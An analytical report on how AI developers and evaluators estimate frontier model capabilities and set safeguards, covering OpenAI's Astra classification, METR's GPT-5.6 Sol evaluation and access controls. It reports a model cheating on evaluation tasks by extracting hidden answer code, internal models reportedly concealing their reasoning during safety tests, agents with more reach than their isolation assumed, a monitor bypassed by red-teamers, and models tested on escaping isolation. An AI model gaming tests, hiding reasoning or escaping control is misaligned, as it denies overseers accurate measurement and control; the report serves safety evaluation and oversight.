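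On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the classification. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also used flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, people inside the company could have used a model with Critical capabilities for another 25 days under weaker controls. However, the confirmation came from OpenAI's own assessment, and one correct warning is not enough to estimate how often such warnings are false. The same document still describes the February model only as one that OpenAI had "treated as" High, so it does not confirm whether that model had High capabilities.

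OpenAI's caution also inconvenienced Astra's users. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that did not appear directly related to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if a user's own software is calling the model, the task stops. The caution did not prevent the release, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September.

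### A bound too wide to use

The safeguards for Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were useful partly because other models did not need them, but if the uncertainty is wide enough, every model does. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

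GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
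| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a developer applies extra safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If METR counts cheating as failure, the developer would not apply them to GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the developer would apply them, even if the threshold were five years of full-time work. When the interval is this wide, an upper confidence bound, meaning an estimate plus a margin for uncertainty, cannot separate safer models from more dangerous ones. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the upper end of 11,400 hours mostly reflects a lack of harder tasks.

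METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement. The bound was so wide that METR had little choice but to give a best guess rather than a worst case. But the other test scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging, and OpenAI also had the right to review the report. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

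The usual scoring is also poorly suited to estimating power. METR counts cheating as failure because it wants to know whether a model can do the work as intended. A power estimate should count any means of reaching a goal, including stealing the answer, so it should be over 270 hours. But a trick that works on a faulty test may fail elsewhere, so this figure is not a reliable measure of power either.

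### What the critics object to

A developer that treats a model as dangerous without deciding whether it is can leave its position unclear. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post arguing that the company had changed an earlier commitment, asked how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one that it treats as if it had. OpenAI was similarly unclear in February 2026. As Fortune (2026) reported, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while the company said in its announcement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. The safeguards were the same either way, so the confusion matters less for immediate safety than for learning whether the caution was justified.

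A cautious classification protects people only as well as the safeguards that follow from it, which makes it more serious if outsiders cannot tell what those safeguards achieve. In *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis of that product's launch, a critic argues that OpenAI's security standard for High models is vague and that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator thezvi, Google's autumn 2026 assessment of that model also failed to rule out that the model had reached several thresholds, and thezvi often could not tell what the reported scores meant. Outsiders who did test safeguards found gaps. The UK AI Security Institute found a general way past the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex after about ten hours of manual work.

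Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may be improvements, but they make it harder to compare classifications from different years.

The critic of ChatGPT agent's launch adds that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy, although its plans for a model acting against its developers' wishes appeared to depend on it. OpenAI's later account of GPT-5.3-Codex supports this complaint. The company said it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task independently for a long time. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI applied safeguards against attacks by users because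 it could not rule out High cybersecurity capability, but it required none for internal use, in part because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. It monitored internal use only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop an action in progress.

### From capability to access

The exemption for internal use matters a great deal when estimating an agent's power, because a model inside a company may have access to code, computers and staff that no customer could give it. In July 2026, agents that evaluators had assumed were isolated turned out to have more reach than that. Even with a correct estimate of the agents' capabilities, the evaluators would have underestimated their power.

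OpenAI has since made access part of its assessments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. Each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and its access. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training and has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

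Withholding a model from the public does not remove its access inside the company. In November, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models had concealed their reasoning during safety tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

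OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This directly reduces a model's power, so errors in estimating that power matter less. The approach depends on the isolation being secure. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to get out, but failed attempts cannot prove that there is no way out.
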